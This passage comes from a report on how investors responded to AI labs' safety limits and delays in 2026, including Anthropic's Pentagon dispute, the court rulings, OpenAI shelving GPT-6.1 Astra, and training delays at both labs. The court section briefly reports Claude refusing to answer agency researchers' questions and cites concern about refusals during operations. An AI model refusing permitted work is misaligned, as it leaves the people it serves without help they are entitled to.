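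Anthropic softened its tone but kept both limits. On 3 March Amodei told a Morgan Stanley conference that he was trying to "de-escalate the situation", and CBS News reported that executives had expressed regret to Pentagon officials over a misunderstanding about the company's role in military action. Investors had asked for something like this, but Anthropic had plenty of its own reasons to calm things down.

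### The court rulings so far

The Pentagon made the designation under two laws on 3 March, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government on one designation and found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech about AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

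The two rulings differed largely over the supplier's motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the California case involved a law that requires a bad motive, and the judge found none. The appeals court read the other law, on federal supply chains, as requiring only that the Pentagon's concern be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for hostile suppliers who might sabotage a product, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

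If the ruling stands, a lab can lose all its Pentagon business for refusing certain uses, even if it refuses openly and in good faith. Investors would have to count that risk as a lasting cost of any similar limit.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

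A win might not bring the classified work back. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of it away from Anthropic by September. A presidential memo in June also barred suppliers from disabling or degrading a model that soldiers depend on unless the government approves.

The dispute barely hurt the company as a whole, and its valuation more than doubled between February and May. Investors might have been less patient in their advice if the dispute had hurt sales to ordinary businesses as much as they feared.

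### After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after the Hugging Face hack, and paused more in September after further incidents. At the end of September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Press accounts of these decisions don't mention any investor objecting, and investors offered OpenAI more money within days of the decision to shelve Astra.

OpenAI was discussing a round of at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026). Investors were the main force behind the talks, which would let OpenAI raise money from them instead of through a stock market listing. They probably did not see the shelved model as a disaster, since they were pressing for a deal that valued the company at over 60% more than in March.

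Altman said that week that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He wanted the company to adapt to its models' new abilities first, and to make its main decisions without the pressures a public company faces. The Los Angeles Times also linked the delay to safety risks. Altman evidently expected public shareholders to make caution harder.

He had other reasons to wait, though, and safety is a more flattering one to give than a poor market. In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, Taube quotes Reena Aggarwal, who heads a financial markets centre at Georgetown University, on volatile markets and high interest rates. Anthropic had also delayed its listing, as had Oura, which makes smart rings, not dangerous AI models.

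By the start of December, OpenAI was struggling to close even a $20 billion round at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Investors complained that its finances were opaque and that it was using up cash too quickly, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The company had a third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion, or $10.9 billion after adjustments. It had also told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month before.

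Some investors resented OpenAI presenting the lower valuation as a favour to them, according to Stephan (2026), in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*. An adviser to wealthy individuals said that none of their clients wanted to take part, which had never happened with an AI lab before. OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had risen by 70% in the third quarter and that its number of business customers had doubled, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

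Nobody in these reports complains about GPT-6.1 Astra. A delayed model can still hurt fundraising indirectly by reducing sales, and an investor who then complains about cash might not mention the model. Landymore also reports that investors feared tighter regulation after the Democrats' success in the midterms. But the weak revenue figures and Anthropic's listing are enough to explain why demand fell between September and December.

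### Anthropic's delays, before and after its listing

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. In May, while the model was still held back, investors put $65 billion into the company at more than two and a half times its February valuation. They may have admired the restraint, or simply seen a company with fast-growing sales and a remarkable model in reserve.

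On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and said no particular incident had caused the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

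The shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value, but for several reasons it is a poor test of whether investors rewarded caution.

Anthropic had already told investors about part of the delay five weeks earlier, in the risk factors of its October prospectus. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that the company said there that it had recently postponed the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month".

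Other factors could also explain the rise. The index company MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also lists speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement on encryption. About 377 million shares were traded, more than a third of the number sold in the listing. The price had already risen 24% from its low on 25 November to the close on 27 November, before Amodei's announcement.

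We can conclude only that investors didn't treat the six-week delay of Anthropic's next model as a serious loss. They had little reason to, because Anthropic had released new versions of its two main model lines on 9 November and could sell those during the delay. A delay of that length also costs much less than withdrawing a product or turning away customers.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A false statement in the prospectus would have exposed the company to lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did move the date. An investor who disliked the decision could have sold but couldn't have stopped it, because the founders control most of the votes.

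| Dispute | The lab's stance | Money at stake | Who pressed, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nov 2023 | Board dismissed Altman, mainly over honesty | Share sale at $86bn; Microsoft's target of $92bn | Microsoft offered staff jobs; Thrive, Khosla and others lobbied; staff threatened to leave | Altman returned within five days; three of the four directors left the board |
| Anthropic and Gulf money, 2024–26 | No Saudi money | Over $100bn in the region, by Amodei's estimate | No known demand from investors; Anthropic wanted capital to keep up with rivals | Took money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi |
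| Anthropic's promise to pause, Feb 2026 | Pause if safeguards fell short | Its place at the frontier | Competitors; no known demand from investors | Dropped the promise |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Contract of up to $200m; sales to government contractors | Government excluded it; investors urged calm in private | Kept both limits, lost the work; courts split |
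| Anthropic's Mythos, Feb–June 2026 | Held the model back | Much of a lead of several months | Nobody, as far as is known | Raised $65bn during the delay |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, Sept 2026 | Shelved the model | Sales; a $30bn round | No known pressure over safety; investors later objected to its finances | Model still held back when talks began; smaller round; listing moved to 2027 |
| Anthropic's next model, Nov 2026 | Delayed training by at least six weeks | Part of a lead of a few months | Nobody, as far as is known | Shares rose 15.9%, partly for other reasons |
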